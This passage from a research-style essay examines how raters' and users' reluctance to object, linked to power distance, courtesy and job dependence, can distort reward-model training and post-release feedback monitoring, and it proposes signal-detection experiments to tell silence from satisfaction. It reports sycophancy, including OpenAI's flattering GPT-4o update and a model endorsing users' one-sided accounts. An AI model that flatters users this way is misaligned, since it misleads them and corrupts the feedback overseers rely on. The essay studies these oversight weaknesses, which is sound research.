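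Leniency matters again when raters flag errors, because they judge each answer on its own. Suppose a rater flags any answer that scores below 0.5. With a leniency of 0 and a c of 0.2, the rater gives the wrong answer B a score of 0.2 and flags it. With a leniency of 0.5, the same rater gives B a score of 0.7 and doesn't flag it, but would still prefer A by 0.8 in a comparison. A developer who treats unflagged answers as good examples would train on B.

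Rewrites could push the model's tone in either direction. If a rater polishes B's wording but leaves the claim about interest rates alone, both versions contain the same mistake, and the reward model learns only that raters like the polish. A bolder but tactful rater might correct the claim and add "perhaps" to soften the correction. If the developer treats this rewrite as better than the original, the reward model may learn to favour hedging. Courtesy towards the AI or its maker would then make the model more cautious, whereas rewarding an authoritative tone has the opposite effect.

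### Dropping the raters who disagree

Developers often remove unreliable raters before training. Coyne explains that they can compare each rater's labels with the designers' existing labels or with those of other raters. Coyne considers agreement a reasonable test when the question has a factual answer or the raters are supposed to apply the designers' views, but a poor one when the raters represent a population whose views differ.

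Even on factual questions, a test based on agreement can favour the wrong raters. Suppose ten people judge many pairs like A and B, and the developer drops anyone who sides with the majority less than half the time.

| Raters | A wins before filtering | Gap before | A wins after filtering | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with c = 1.5, 3 with c = 0.2 | 47% | −0.11 | 38% | −0.50 |
| 3 with c = 1.5, 7 with c = 0.2 | 60% | 0.39 | 69% | 0.80 |

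In the first row, the filter removes the three people who usually spot the mistake, and a slight preference for the wrong answer becomes a strong one. In the second row, it removes the three people swayed by tone, and the data improve. The developer sees higher agreement in both cases. The effect would be weaker in a real project, because most pairs don't contain a hedged correct answer and a confident wrong one, and the two groups would often agree on other pairs.

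Checking raters against known answers instead avoids the mistake in the first row.

Majority voting can also remove individual raters' objections from the data. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) compared patterns in different demographic groups' safety labels with patterns in the majority's labels. For most groups, it found rules that marked some content as unsafe when the majority had called it safe. A model trained only on the majority's labels would not learn those objections.

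Lin and colleagues filter pairs of answers instead of raters. They train a first reward model on all the data, then keep the pairs whose two answers it scores very differently. When GPT-4 judged a sample of pairs repeatedly, its choices were more consistent for pairs with larger score gaps, so the method seems to select clearer cases. But it would probably discard a pair like A and B if the two groups of raters were evenly mixed. It could keep the pair if nearly everyone preferred the wrong answer, because the first reward model would have learned that preference too.

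Ghafouri and colleagues reversed 18.6% of majority verdicts on harm by using a different filter, which removes people who seem inconsistent with themselves. They divided the 100 raters in PluriHarms at the median of an inconsistency score, then repeatedly drew five raters and counted a request as harmful if most of the five rated it above 50.

The paper's appendix suggests a smaller effect. Compared with the labels from all the raters, using only the consistent half changed the label for 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11%. Using only the inconsistent half changed it for 11 prompts. The 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%. The paper's other main figure, a shift of 13 points in the average rating, is the difference between the two halves. If the halves are equal in size, removing the inconsistent one would move the overall average by about half as much.

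Raters who were less consistent also gave lower harm ratings on average, with a strong correlation (−.65). Reluctance to object could produce this pattern if people with no firm view let things pass, but the pattern may also come from how inconsistency was scored. The score measures how much a person's ratings vary among requests on the same theme, such as self-harm, compared with random sets of that person's ratings. PluriHarms includes both milder and more dangerous requests by design. A careful rater who gives a worried question about self-harm 10 and a request for instructions 90 may therefore count as inconsistent, while someone who gives both 90 looks consistent and strict.

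Repeated ratings of the same exchange by the same person give more direct evidence of inconsistency. In PRISM, the preference dataset from 75 countries, one person rated a simple exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. A rater like this has a b close to zero, at least for greetings.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in inconsistency. They didn't test power distance, and all the PluriHarms raters were in the United States, so the result can't show whether this kind of filter would affect some countries more than others. They also leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

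### Biases that reward models already have

Reward models favour a confident tone. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, comparing direct answers with the same answers prefaced by "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". All five models significantly preferred wrong answers without the hedge to wrong answers with it. When only the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy in picking it over a wrong answer fell by 22.6% on average.

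This result is very close to the invented comparison between A and B. It shows that reward models have something like c, but not that they learned it from deferential raters. Raters anywhere may like direct answers, and hedged answers in the training data may have been worse in other ways.

A reward model can also exaggerate what people like. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that four reward models favoured jargon and vague statements considerably more than human judges did. Developers' attempts to remove a bias can also reverse it. Fein and colleagues found that an older reward model favoured long answers, but several newer ones sometimes chose a short wrong answer over a long correct one after their developers had tried to remove the preference for length from the data. Inferring raters' attitudes from a reward model's biases is therefore risky.

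Research on dialect raises the same problem. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English spoken by many Black people in the United States and Canada. The models picked the better answer 4 percentage points less often on average when software had translated the prompts and answers into this variety. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17. One model correctly favoured a refusal when the prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in mainstream English, but favoured the answer that gave the PIN when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

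All 17 models also gave lower rewards to the translated texts than to the mainstream originals. But with pairs of texts that people had written or translated, only six models gave clearly higher rewards to mainstream English, while nine gave clearly higher rewards to African American Language. Awkward machine translation may therefore explain much of the first result, although the second test was also flawed because its texts were mostly social media posts with no prompt. The study suggests that African American Language is too rare in preference data, which could lower the models' accuracy even if no rater was prejudiced against it.

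### Unequal effects across countries

None of this research isolates power distance, and neither do the studies that compare countries. To isolate it, researchers would need to train separate reward models on the judgments of people who accept hierarchy and people who don't, giving both groups the same answers to judge, the same pay and the same instructions. Existing comparisons mostly test whose preferences a finished model matches.

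*Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often nine reward models agreed with the choices of PRISM participants from different regions. The gap between the regions each model agreed with most and least often ranged from 2.7 to 8.1 percentage points, and was statistically significant for eight of the nine. Li and colleagues suspect that the models' raters are concentrated in a few countries where English is common and wages are low, but they had no data on where the raters lived. People in different regions also asked different questions, which may explain part of the gap.

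*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) found a larger effect when it followed several models, now old, through training. In one test, the models had to guess a secret word from conversations in which American, Indian or Nigerian players gave each other hints about it. Before training as assistants, the models did about equally badly with all three varieties of English. Afterwards, they did better with all of them, but the gap between the varieties grew from about 1 percentage point to as much as 17.

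Most of this gap opened when the models learned to imitate example answers, before they were trained on preferences. That first stage raised Mistral's accuracy by 29 points for American English, 20 for Nigerian English and 15 for Indian English. Preference training added much less. Three of the four finished chat models also learned from GPT-4's judgments instead of human ones, so deferential raters can't have affected them directly. The fourth, Llama 2 Chat, used human feedback, but its developer had not released the intermediate version needed to see what that feedback changed.

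Training also moved the models' answers to opinion surveys closer to those of Americans than to those of people in China, Jordan and Nigeria. All three countries are more hierarchical than the United States by Hofstede's measure, but so is Brazil, and the models did not move away from Brazilian opinions in the same way. The shift is therefore weak evidence that training neglects people high in power distance. It also concerns agreement with American opinions, which is different from letting errors pass.

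Ryan and colleagues found a bias in a reward model that did not carry over to the model trained with it. They gave the reward model for Starling, another chat model, questions such as which country has the best flag, with different countries filled in as the answer. It rated 99.4% of other countries below the United States, and its ranking correlated at .85 or more with how Americans rated other countries in opinion polls. Starling's own ranking had little in common with the reward model's and closely resembled that of the model Starling was built on. They concluded that the training prompts probably contained few questions of this kind, so the reward model had little effect on how Starling answered them.

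In other cases, differences between reward models do carry over. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained copies of one language model with 17 reward models. The better a reward model was at picking the culturally appropriate answer out of four, the better its copy did on other cultural tests. Reward model accuracy accounted for more than 60% of the differences in the copies' scores. Some of this may reflect general quality, since a good reward model is likely to be good at many things. But the copies learned from varied multilingual prompts, which gave the reward models more chance to influence how the copies handled cultural questions.

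If this explanation is right, a preference for an authoritative tone is more likely to reach the trained model than an opinion about flags, because few training prompts ask for the best flag, while almost any answer can sound more or less certain.

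## How reluctance to object changes what monitoring sees after release

Raters have to give a verdict on every answer they see, but most users of a released system never give one. If a chatbot tells someone that higher interest rates forced inflation up, the developer learns of the error only if that person does something that gets recorded. Reluctance to object could therefore distort monitoring more than training. How much more depends on which recorded actions the developer counts.

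### Signals that need an open objection and signals that don't

| Signal | What the user does | Open objection? | What else can produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs down | Clicks a button | Yes, but in private | Dislike of a correct answer |
| Complaint or incident report | Describes a problem or harm to the developer, an employer or a regulator | Yes, and it takes time | A misunderstanding |
| Correction in the conversation | Tells the AI that it is wrong | Yes, to the AI itself | A mistake by the user |
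| Repeated or rephrased question | Asks again | No | Wanting a second version |
| Skimming | Moves on without reading properly | No | Being in a hurry |
| Abandoned conversation | Leaves | No | A good answer that settled the matter |

Users rarely object openly. In 40,000 sessions with AI assistants, *UXBench* (2026) counted 65 clicks on the dislike button, 199 complaints and 187 messages dismissing the answer. Users repeated a question 10,337 times and rephrased one 4,773 times, which together is more than 30 times the number of open objections.

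A user can ask again to get a better answer without having to say that the first one was bad. Counting repeated questions should therefore miss much less dissatisfaction among users reluctant to object than counting dislikes does. But *UXBench* derived its rules for detecting hidden dissatisfaction from what users did around the time they clicked dislike. If people who never click dislike show displeasure differently, those rules will miss some of it.

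Users may also object in ways that look like success. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) describes a website where an AI comments on research papers, and users can vote on each comment or mark it as resolved. Users marked as resolved 41% of the comments they had voted down, compared with 24% of those they had voted up. Some users probably marked comments as resolved to get rid of ones they disagreed with.

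### Why fewer reports can mean more errors

If each conversation contains at most one error, the number of errors that users report is:

reports = conversations × error rate × noticing rate × reporting rate

In an invented example, a developer receives reports from two countries with equally observant users.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Error rate | 5% | 10% |
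| Errors | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Errors noticed (60%) | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| Reporting rate | 10% | 4% |
| Reports | 300 | 240 |

The system looks 20% better in country B, although it fails there twice as often.

The developer knows only the number of conversations and the number of reports. For country B, that gives 24 reports per 10,000 conversations, which at least three explanations fit equally well:

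- The system makes errors in 10% of conversations, and users notice 60% of them but report only 4% of those they notice.
- It makes errors in only 4% of conversations, and users are as outspoken as those in country A.
- It makes errors in 10% of conversations, and users are just as outspoken but notice only 24% of the errors.

If the second explanation is right, the system already works better than in country A. Collecting more conversations doesn't show which explanation is right, because it only makes the figure of 24 per 10,000 more precise.

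Reports are more useful for following one country over time than for comparing countries. If reports from country B rise from 240 to 480 while its users stay the same, the error rate has probably doubled. But the developer may learn of a new fault later in country B. If a fault affects 1% of conversations and the developer investigates after 50 reports, it takes about 83,000 conversations to reach that number in country A and 208,000 in country B. The fault therefore affects two and a half times as many people in country B before the developer investigates.

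A noticing rate of 60% is realistic for subtle problems. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, studied GPT-5.6's replies to people who were venting or seeking advice online. Some replies endorsed the person's version of events or moral judgment of others, which could make a conflict worse. Lay raters, by majority vote, recognised only 60% of the cases that two clinically trained raters had both identified. Even outspoken users can't report the other 40% if they don't notice them.

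The lay raters also wrongly flagged about 14% of the replies that didn't have the problem. If users in country A made that mistake as often, about 13,300 good answers would look wrong to them, compared with 3,000 real errors they noticed. Most of the reports could then be false alarms, and a country might have few reports because its users make fewer false ones.

Measuring the share of votes that are positive, instead of counting reports, doesn't solve the problem. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a deployed system whose feedback suggested that 34% of its answers were satisfactory, when the corrected estimate was 83%. Leaving aside differences between topics, this would happen if dissatisfied users were about nine and a half times as likely to vote as satisfied ones. If users in another country were only half as willing to vote an answer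 down, about 51% of their votes would be positive for answers of the same quality.

Morandi and Viswanathan also simulated biased voting on a public dataset of AI answers, treating GPT-4's scores as the true quality. Without outside information about how readily people vote, their statistical models' quality estimates were off by 22 to 33 percentage points, because many combinations of quality and voting rates fit the same votes. With rough advance estimates of how voting works, the error fell to between 4 and 13 points.

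Morandi and Viswanathan believe that developers can get these estimates from the feedback itself. This seems too optimistic, because the ratio of thumbs down to thumbs up depends on both how many answers were bad and how readily people object. A developer who applied estimates from country A to country B would also overrate the system in B.

### How much feedback chat logs contain

Users give far more feedback in conversation than through rating buttons. *Reading Between the Lines* found thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings on only about 0.6% of turns with the coding assistant it studied. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) found feedback in 485 of 1,000 multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT models, and in 454 of 1,000 from LMSYS, a collection from a website where people compare models.

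The amount of feedback found in follow-up messages depends heavily on who labels them and how. When *WildReward* (2026) used an AI model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages in WildChat, 17% were negative, 1% were positive and the rest were neutral. Liu and colleagues labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and marked feedback in about nine out of ten follow-up messages. They used a broad definition of feedback and could recognise hints that software misses. A gap this large between methods could easily hide a difference between countries.

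People seem to use feedback buttons mostly to approve and written feedback mostly to object. *Ai2 Scholar QA* (2025), which describes an AI research assistant, reports that 85% of its 2,433 thumbs ratings were positive. For Claude, Sharma and colleagues report about 76% in October 2024 and 73% in November. In WildChat, by contrast, negative follow-up messages outnumbered positive ones 17 to 1. These are different products with different users, but a developer who looked only at the buttons could easily overestimate how satisfied users are.

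Even the text of a conversation shows only part of what users think. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) used 107 English conversations in which people had marked the ChatGPT replies that dissatisfied them. It tested methods for detecting this dissatisfaction from the user's next message, alone or with earlier messages. The best method scored about 33%, on a scale where random guessing scores 17.8% and perfect detection scores 100%.

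Abrupt changes in style were among the clues to users' dissatisfaction. One user who had asked for a short Instagram profile for a watch shop then wrote only "SHORTER". In a language with elaborate polite forms, the same displeasure might appear as a slightly cooler phrase or not at all. A detector tuned to English could then make users of that language look more satisfied than they are.

None of these totals shows whether users in Manila object less than users in Stockholm. The best evidence for comparing countries comes from shoppers and travellers.

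### Complaints in shops

Luria, Levanon and colleagues (2015), in *Status, National Culture and Customers’ Propensity to Complain*, analysed a 2003 survey of 8,479 people in 12 European countries. Respondents said whether they had ever had to complain to a salesperson, retailer or service provider, and whether they did complain, or would if they had to. The researchers treat the first answer as a measure of recognising problems and the second as a measure of the intention to complain, so the two roughly correspond to the noticing and reporting rates.

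Recognising problems and intending to complain were both less common in countries with higher power distance. In the published country figures, their correlations with Hofstede's index are −.70 and −.77 respectively. For example, 64% of Danes said they did or would complain, compared with 39% of Greeks. This is some of the best support for the hypothesis, because it concerns objecting to a company rather than to a boss.

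But uncertainty avoidance correlates even more strongly with the intention to complain, at −.90. The two cultural scores correlate with each other at .75 across these countries. After controlling for uncertainty avoidance, the correlation between power distance and the intention to complain is only −.32, which is not significant with 12 countries. The study tested the two scores in separate models, so its results can't show which one matters. The pattern could come from a wish to avoid unpredictable arguments rather than from respect for rank.

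The answers about recognising problems are also ambiguous. People who said they had never had to complain may have overlooked bad service, received good service, or felt that no problem obliges a customer to complain.

Formal complaints, which people would make by letter, fax or email, had no significant relation to power distance (the correlation in the country figures is −.20). People may find it easier to contradict a company in writing than in person. That would be encouraging for AI developers, since users can click a feedback button without facing anyone. But only 13% of those who would complain preferred to do it formally, and writing a letter also takes effort and education.

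People may also keep quiet because they expect nothing to happen. Blodgett, Bakir and colleagues, in *Customer Complaint Behavior*, compared 68 Indians living in the United States with 72 in India. The groups did not differ significantly in power distance or four other cultural values. But Indian shops rarely gave cash refunds, and when participants imagined that a new shirt had split at the seam, those in India thought a refund much less likely (an average rating of 3.07, compared with 5.76 in the United States).

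That experiment measured what people expected from shops, and the researchers used those expectations to infer how readily people would complain. Blodgett, Bakir and colleagues (2018) later tested complaints more directly in *Cross-national differences in complaint behavior*, which compared people in China, India and Mexico with immigrants from those countries and with native-born Americans. Refund and return policies had a large effect on complaints, while culture had only a minor one. Emigrants may differ from people who stay, but the result suggests that an AI company could get more reports from a country where users rarely report problems by showing them that it acts on their reports.

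### Ratings of hotels and airlines

Online reviews resemble thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings more closely than complaints do, and the direction of their relation to power distance varies. In *How power distance affects online hotel ratings*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2018) found that guests with higher power distance gave lower ratings in more than 243,000 reviews of hotels in American cities. In *How do online reviewers’ cultural traits and perceived experience influence hotel online ratings?*, Mariani and Predvoditeleva (2019) found the same among foreign guests in Moscow, using 74,284 reviews. Both results contradict the expectation that people from hierarchical countries will rate companies leniently.

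Airline passengers showed the opposite pattern. *Flying to Quality*, by Stamolampros, Korfiatis and colleagues, analysed 557,208 reviews and found that passengers from countries with higher power distance gave higher ratings. The effect was small. A score 50 points higher on Hofstede's index raised the odds of a better rating by only about 16%.

In the English-language reviews, however, passengers from those countries criticized staff more and complained more about delays and baggage fees than other passengers who gave the same rating. They may have rated generously while still describing the problems frankly. A developer who reads only the ratings would miss these complaints. Passengers who write in English may not be typical of their countries, however.

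The different signs may reflect whether the customer or the provider has the higher status. Mariani and Predvoditeleva argue that hotel staff rank below the guest, so guests who accept hierarchy expect excellent service and punish anything less. Stamolampros and colleagues expected passengers to defer to airlines' authority and expertise. By the same logic, users high in power distance would criticise an AI more if they saw it as a servant and less if they saw it as an expert. But this explanation fits either sign, so it is hard to disprove unless researchers also measure how people see the provider.

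*Hotel's online reviews and ratings* (2019) looked at 1,821 reviews of a single hotel and found that detailed reviews tended to come from guests with low power distance. If the same is true of AI users, complaints from hierarchical countries could be less detailed, and so harder to act on, even when they are just as frequent.

### Other reasons for a quiet country

AI models are often worse in languages other than English, as the Bengali answers in *JuICE* suggest, so the number of reports from a country may reflect the quality of the answers as much as the culture. If the AI makes twice as many errors in one country as in another, but users there are half as likely to report the errors they notice, the developer will receive the same number of reports from both. The developer could then wrongly conclude that the countries don't differ in answer quality or in users' willingness to object.

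Product design can also affect reporting rates more than culture does. Users gave dislikes in about 0.16% of sessions in *UXBench*, but voted down 1.0% of the AI's comments on research papers and roughly 1.2% of the answers from *Ai2 Scholar QA*. That is about a sevenfold range, compared with a two-and-a-half-fold gap between the invented countries A and B. Some of the range must come from differences in quality and in what the studies counted. Still, if people in one country mostly reach a model through another company's app that has no feedback buttons, they will look satisfied in the feedback data even if they aren't.

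Complaint rates also depend on who the users are. In the European survey, older people and those who had left school before 16 were less likely to say they would complain. An AI system used by students and programmers in one country and by the general public in another will probably get more objections in the first, even if the two countries have the same culture. Where switching is easy, there may also be few complaints because dissatisfied users have left for a competitor.

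### When users like the mistake

OpenAI's update that made GPT-4o more flattering shows that feedback can mislead even when users have no reason to be shy. OpenAI acknowledges that thumbs data, which the update used as a reward, can favour agreeable answers. The company's tests before launch generally looked good, but none specifically tracked sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

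Users who enjoy flattery may not notice that anything is wrong, or may notice and click thumbs up anyway, so making them more outspoken would only produce more approval.

User feedback also helped reveal the problem. OpenAI watched early usage and internal signals, including feedback, for two days after the launch and concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It has since promised to let doubts from expert testers block a launch even when user trials go well, and to let volunteers try some models early. People who volunteer to give feedback are probably more willing than most to object. They should find more errors, but the developer can't use their feedback to estimate how many errors ordinary users notice but don't report.

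Newer models can please users in similar ways. Chi and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 endorsed people's own version of events more often when told to act as a friend than as a therapist. Lay raters found the two roles about equally helpful.

### Overseers who have a boss

Some people monitor AI as part of their job. A bank employee who checks an AI's loan recommendations, for example, may have to contradict both the system and the manager who chose it. Power distance should affect this employee more than someone chatting with an AI at home, because the employee has a real superior, and Hofstede's index partly measures fear of disagreeing with one's manager.

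Research on speaking up at work supports this, though it doesn't concern AI. Luria and colleagues cite a study by Botero and Van Dyne, who found that employees higher in power distance spoke up less. They also cite evidence that people in senior positions are less afraid of retaliation. A bank may therefore hear of fewer errors if it gives the checking to its most junior staff rather than senior staff.

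Each level of management that reports pass through can reduce the number that reach the developer. Suppose an AI makes 100 errors and an employee notices 60. If the employee reports half of these and the manager passes on half of the reports, 15 errors reach the developer. A second manager who also passes on half would reduce that to seven or eight.

An overseer's silence can also do more harm than a private user's, because the company may record it as proof that a human checked the decision. If approving a recommendation takes one click but rejecting it requires a written explanation to the manager, the AI will look more accurate than it is. This could happen in any country, since even employees who don't defer to rank prefer to avoid extra work.

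Hierarchy can also increase the number of objections. Raters might object more if they know that the designers want errors found. If a manager demands ten rejections a week, deferential employees may submit ten even when the AI has made only three mistakes.

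## Telling silence from satisfaction: tests and corrections

Raters or users who rarely object may be satisfied or may be keeping quiet. A developer can find out which by planting errors in the AI's answers and checking whether people flag them. To distinguish errors people missed from errors they noticed but didn't report, the developer also has to include correct answers and count how often people flag those by mistake.

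### Hits and false alarms

Psychologists analyse such judgments with signal detection theory, which they first applied to perception. A person who flags a wrong answer scores a hit, and a person who flags a sound one raises a false alarm. From the two rates, researchers can calculate sensitivity (d′), which is how well someone tells wrong answers from sound ones, and the criterion (c), which is how suspicious someone has to be before objecting. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

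d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −(z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)) / 2

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. Someone who can't tell wrong answers from right ones has a d′ of 0. A positive c means the person leans towards silence.

In an invented example, three groups each judge 100 wrong answers and 100 sound ones.

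| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 69 | 40 | 40 |
| Sound answers flagged | 16 | 4 | 23 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Groups A and B are equally good at telling wrong answers from right ones, but people in B need to be surer before they object. Groups B and C report the same number of real errors, but C also raises far more false alarms, which suggests that people in C mainly have trouble recognizing errors.

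The share of correct judgments can't replace these measures. In a worked example from the University of Birmingham, doctors and an automated detector are both right 80% of the time. The doctors catch 80% of cases with a 20% false-alarm rate, while the detector catches 98% with a 38% false-alarm rate. The detector has higher sensitivity (2.36 against 1.68) but is much more biased toward a positive answer.

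The same calculation changes how one might read a small experiment. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes 24 professionals, mostly in the United States and Britain, who each saw 15 AI answers to reasoning questions, seven of them with a wrong conclusion. When the answers were short, people rejected about 25% of the wrong ones and 29% of the sound ones, so their d′ was about −0.1. They couldn't tell the difference, so encouraging them to speak up would not have helped, although the 25% alone could look like reluctance to contradict the AI. When the answers were of medium length, they rejected 54% of the wrong ones and 19% of the sound ones, and their d′ was 1.0. Since each length had only two or three wrong answers on average, the questions themselves may explain the difference between lengths.

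Signal detection analysis can also make silence look like lack of skill, because it is based on the assumption that people drop their weakest suspicions first. If the members of group A instead withheld half of their objections at random, including ones they were certain of, they would flag about 35 wrong answers and 8 sound ones. Their d′ would fall from 1.5 to 1.0, even though they had not become worse at spotting errors.

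A developer can check for this by showing people a wrong and a sound answer to the same question and asking which is better. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, a person's accuracy should be Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the inverse of z. A d′ of 1.0 predicts 76% and a d′ of 1.5 predicts 86%. If people choose correctly 86% of the time when their flags predict only 76%, they probably know more than they report. The prediction assumes that suspicion follows bell curves of equal width for wrong and sound answers. That assumption is often doubtful, and researchers can test it only if people rate their confidence instead of just answering yes or no.

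### What existing tests with planted errors show

For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI had contractors hide subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written. Other contractors, from the pool used to train ChatGPT and with a median of five years' Python experience, then reviewed the code. They caught substantially fewer bugs than AI models that are now old. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to shorter reviews, then to gaps in the contractors' knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs. People can evidently miss many errors without any deference to the AI. The AI reviewers also found hundreds of errors in training data that raters had called "flawless".

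Such tests can be slow. The contractors took a median of about 50 minutes per answer, and at that rate one person would need about 83 hours for 100 answers. Short factual answers would take much less time. Planted errors may also differ from natural ones. OpenAI's planted errors were harder to spot and more severe than the bugs raters had caught in ordinary work, so the share of errors people catch in a test isn't the share they normally catch. And a developer can't responsibly plant errors in a public chatbot, where someone might act on them.

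Wrong AI advice can mislead trained people. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six cases in 2025 and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. Deliberate errors in three of the suggestions lowered average accuracy across all six cases by 14 percentage points, after adjustment. If the errors didn't affect the other three cases, accuracy fell by about 28 points in the cases with errors. Politeness is an unlikely cause, because the physicians wrote their own diagnoses and didn't have to tell anyone that the AI was wrong.

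The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82% to 46%. An experiment comparing cultures would therefore have to measure skill separately, because a less experienced group could otherwise look more deferential.

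### An experiment to separate the explanations

Neither medical experiment was designed to compare cultures. An experiment that is should choose countries so that power distance doesn't simply follow income. Britain (35 on Hofstede's index) and France (68) are both rich, while Argentina (49) and Mexico (81) are poorer and share a language. The main comparison would be between people in the same country, and repeating it in all four would test whether the result holds.

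Researchers would first measure each person's power distance orientation, using equal numbers of statements for and against hierarchy to cancel out the tendency to agree with any statement. They would also test each person's knowledge of the subject and ask how much their household depends on income from rating.

Everyone would then judge the same 60 short answers in their own language. Thirty would contain a planted error, such as the claim that higher interest rates forced inflation up. Another 20 answers, half of them wrong, would be in a second language. A few pairs of answers would test whether people can pick the sound one. The researchers would assign three conditions at random:

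- The instructions attribute the answers to an expert AI, to a junior AI still in training, or to no named source.
- The client sees each objection with the rater's name on it, or only the researchers see it.
- The rater has guaranteed work for six months, or the client decides each week whether to continue.

| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Power distance | People who accept hierarchy have a higher criterion than their compatriots when the AI is an expert, but not when it is a junior |
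| Courtesy | The criterion rises when the client can see objections, even among raters with guaranteed work |
| Dependence | The criterion rises under the client's eye mainly among raters without guaranteed work, and most among those who need the money |
| Language | The same people object less, or less accurately, in their second language |
| Skill | Sensitivity is low in every condition, and people also choose badly between pairs |

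People who accept hierarchy may also check an expert's answers less carefully, in which case their sensitivity will fall but their criterion may not change. That would be over-reliance, and letting them respond privately wouldn't fix it. If they hold back only when the client is watching, no matter who the answer is attributed to, they are deferring to the client rather than to the AI. The clearest evidence against power distance would be a difference between countries in how often people object, with no relation within any country between people's power-distance orientation and how often they object.

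The experiment depends on people believing the labels, and most participants in the earlier experiment with stars on uniforms seem to have ignored the stars. Simpler labels can work. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) found that fallacious comments misled people more easily when the label named a human, or a human working with AI, than in its other conditions. At the end of the experiment, the researchers should ask participants how much authority they thought the source had.

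Researchers should also check that the planted errors are equally fair to raters from every country. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard test that compares people from different groups who have the same total score. If French and Mexican raters with equal totals differ sharply on one error, that error probably depends on local knowledge, and the researchers should drop it.

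Suppose power distance orientation correlates at .2 with the criterion when the AI is an expert and not at all when it is a junior. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the researchers would need about 385 people for each source, or nearly 1,200 in all. At about an hour and a half each, they would have to pay for more than 1,700 hours of judging, which a large AI company could afford but most university teams could not.

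### Comparisons, shared examples and rater models

Asking people to choose between two answers is the simplest correction. Stanislaw and Todorov note that such a choice involves no criterion, so groups A and B would both choose the sound answer 86% of the time, even though one group flags far more than the other. In the student surveys, ranking also gave a more plausible picture of how countries differ. But comparisons don't show when both answers are wrong or remove a preference for a confident tone. A "both are wrong" button would help with the first problem but bring back the criterion, because people would have to decide how sure to be before pressing it.

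Anchoring vignettes are examples that everyone rates, to reveal how each person uses the rating scale. Suppose the examples are a poor, a fair and an excellent answer. A strict rater gives them 1, 2 and 4 stars, and a generous rater gives them 3, 4 and 5. If both give a new answer 3 stars, the strict rater has placed it between fair and excellent, while the generous rater has put it level with the poor one. Including five examples for every 100 ordinary answers would add only about 5% to the cost.

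The method works only if raters see the quality of the examples in the same way and judge the examples as they judge everything else. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) used answers already known to be right or wrong as anchors for AI judges. The judges' average ratings of right and wrong answers differed by 1.6 points on a five-point scale, and by 3.3 points when the judges could see the correct answer. Human raters might also need to be told which examples are wrong. But criticising an example that the developer has already called wrong takes no courage, so their ratings of it may not show how they treat errors they find themselves.

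A third option is a statistical model with a term for each rater. Peh and colleagues give the formula of the many-facet Rasch model, which here would be:

log(chance of rating k / chance of rating k − 1) = quality of the answer − difficulty of the question − severity of the rater − threshold for rating k

The model can separate a rater's severity from an answer's quality only if raters judge some of the same answers. These overlapping ratings cost money, and the developer has to keep measuring severity because it can drift. *Rating the Raters* shows how to add new raters to an existing scale. It held fixed the values that human ratings had established for online comments and estimated only how AI raters differed. A developer could add newly hired people the same way.

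A single severity term does not correct for a rater who is lenient only towards confident answers. Using survey questions to adjust for a rater's habit of agreeing is no more reliable. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas report that two common measures of acquiescence correlated weakly or very weakly with each other, so the correction would depend on which one was used.

### Asking in private, asking for faults and asking locally

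Anonymous channels should help people who fear the client, and the Malaysian employees who tested a spreadsheet were franker on paper than in person. Anonymity may do less to reduce a habit of agreeing. One of the studies that Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas list found as much acquiescence on the web as face to face. Full anonymity also prevents the developer from asking what a rater meant or estimating the rater's severity. An independent firm could keep the names and pass on only code numbers, though raters would have to trust it.

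Developers can also ask raters directly for a fault, for example by telling them to name the weakest claim in every answer. Raters who defer to the client can then criticise the AI by following instructions. Stanislaw and Todorov cite evidence that instructions affected jurors in a similar way. The judge's definition of reasonable doubt changed their readiness to convict, but not their ability to tell guilty defendants from innocent ones.

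The drawback is more false alarms. Suppose such a request lowers group B's criterion from 1.0 to 0, and 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong.

| | Before the request | After the request |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 20 of 50 | 39 of 50 |
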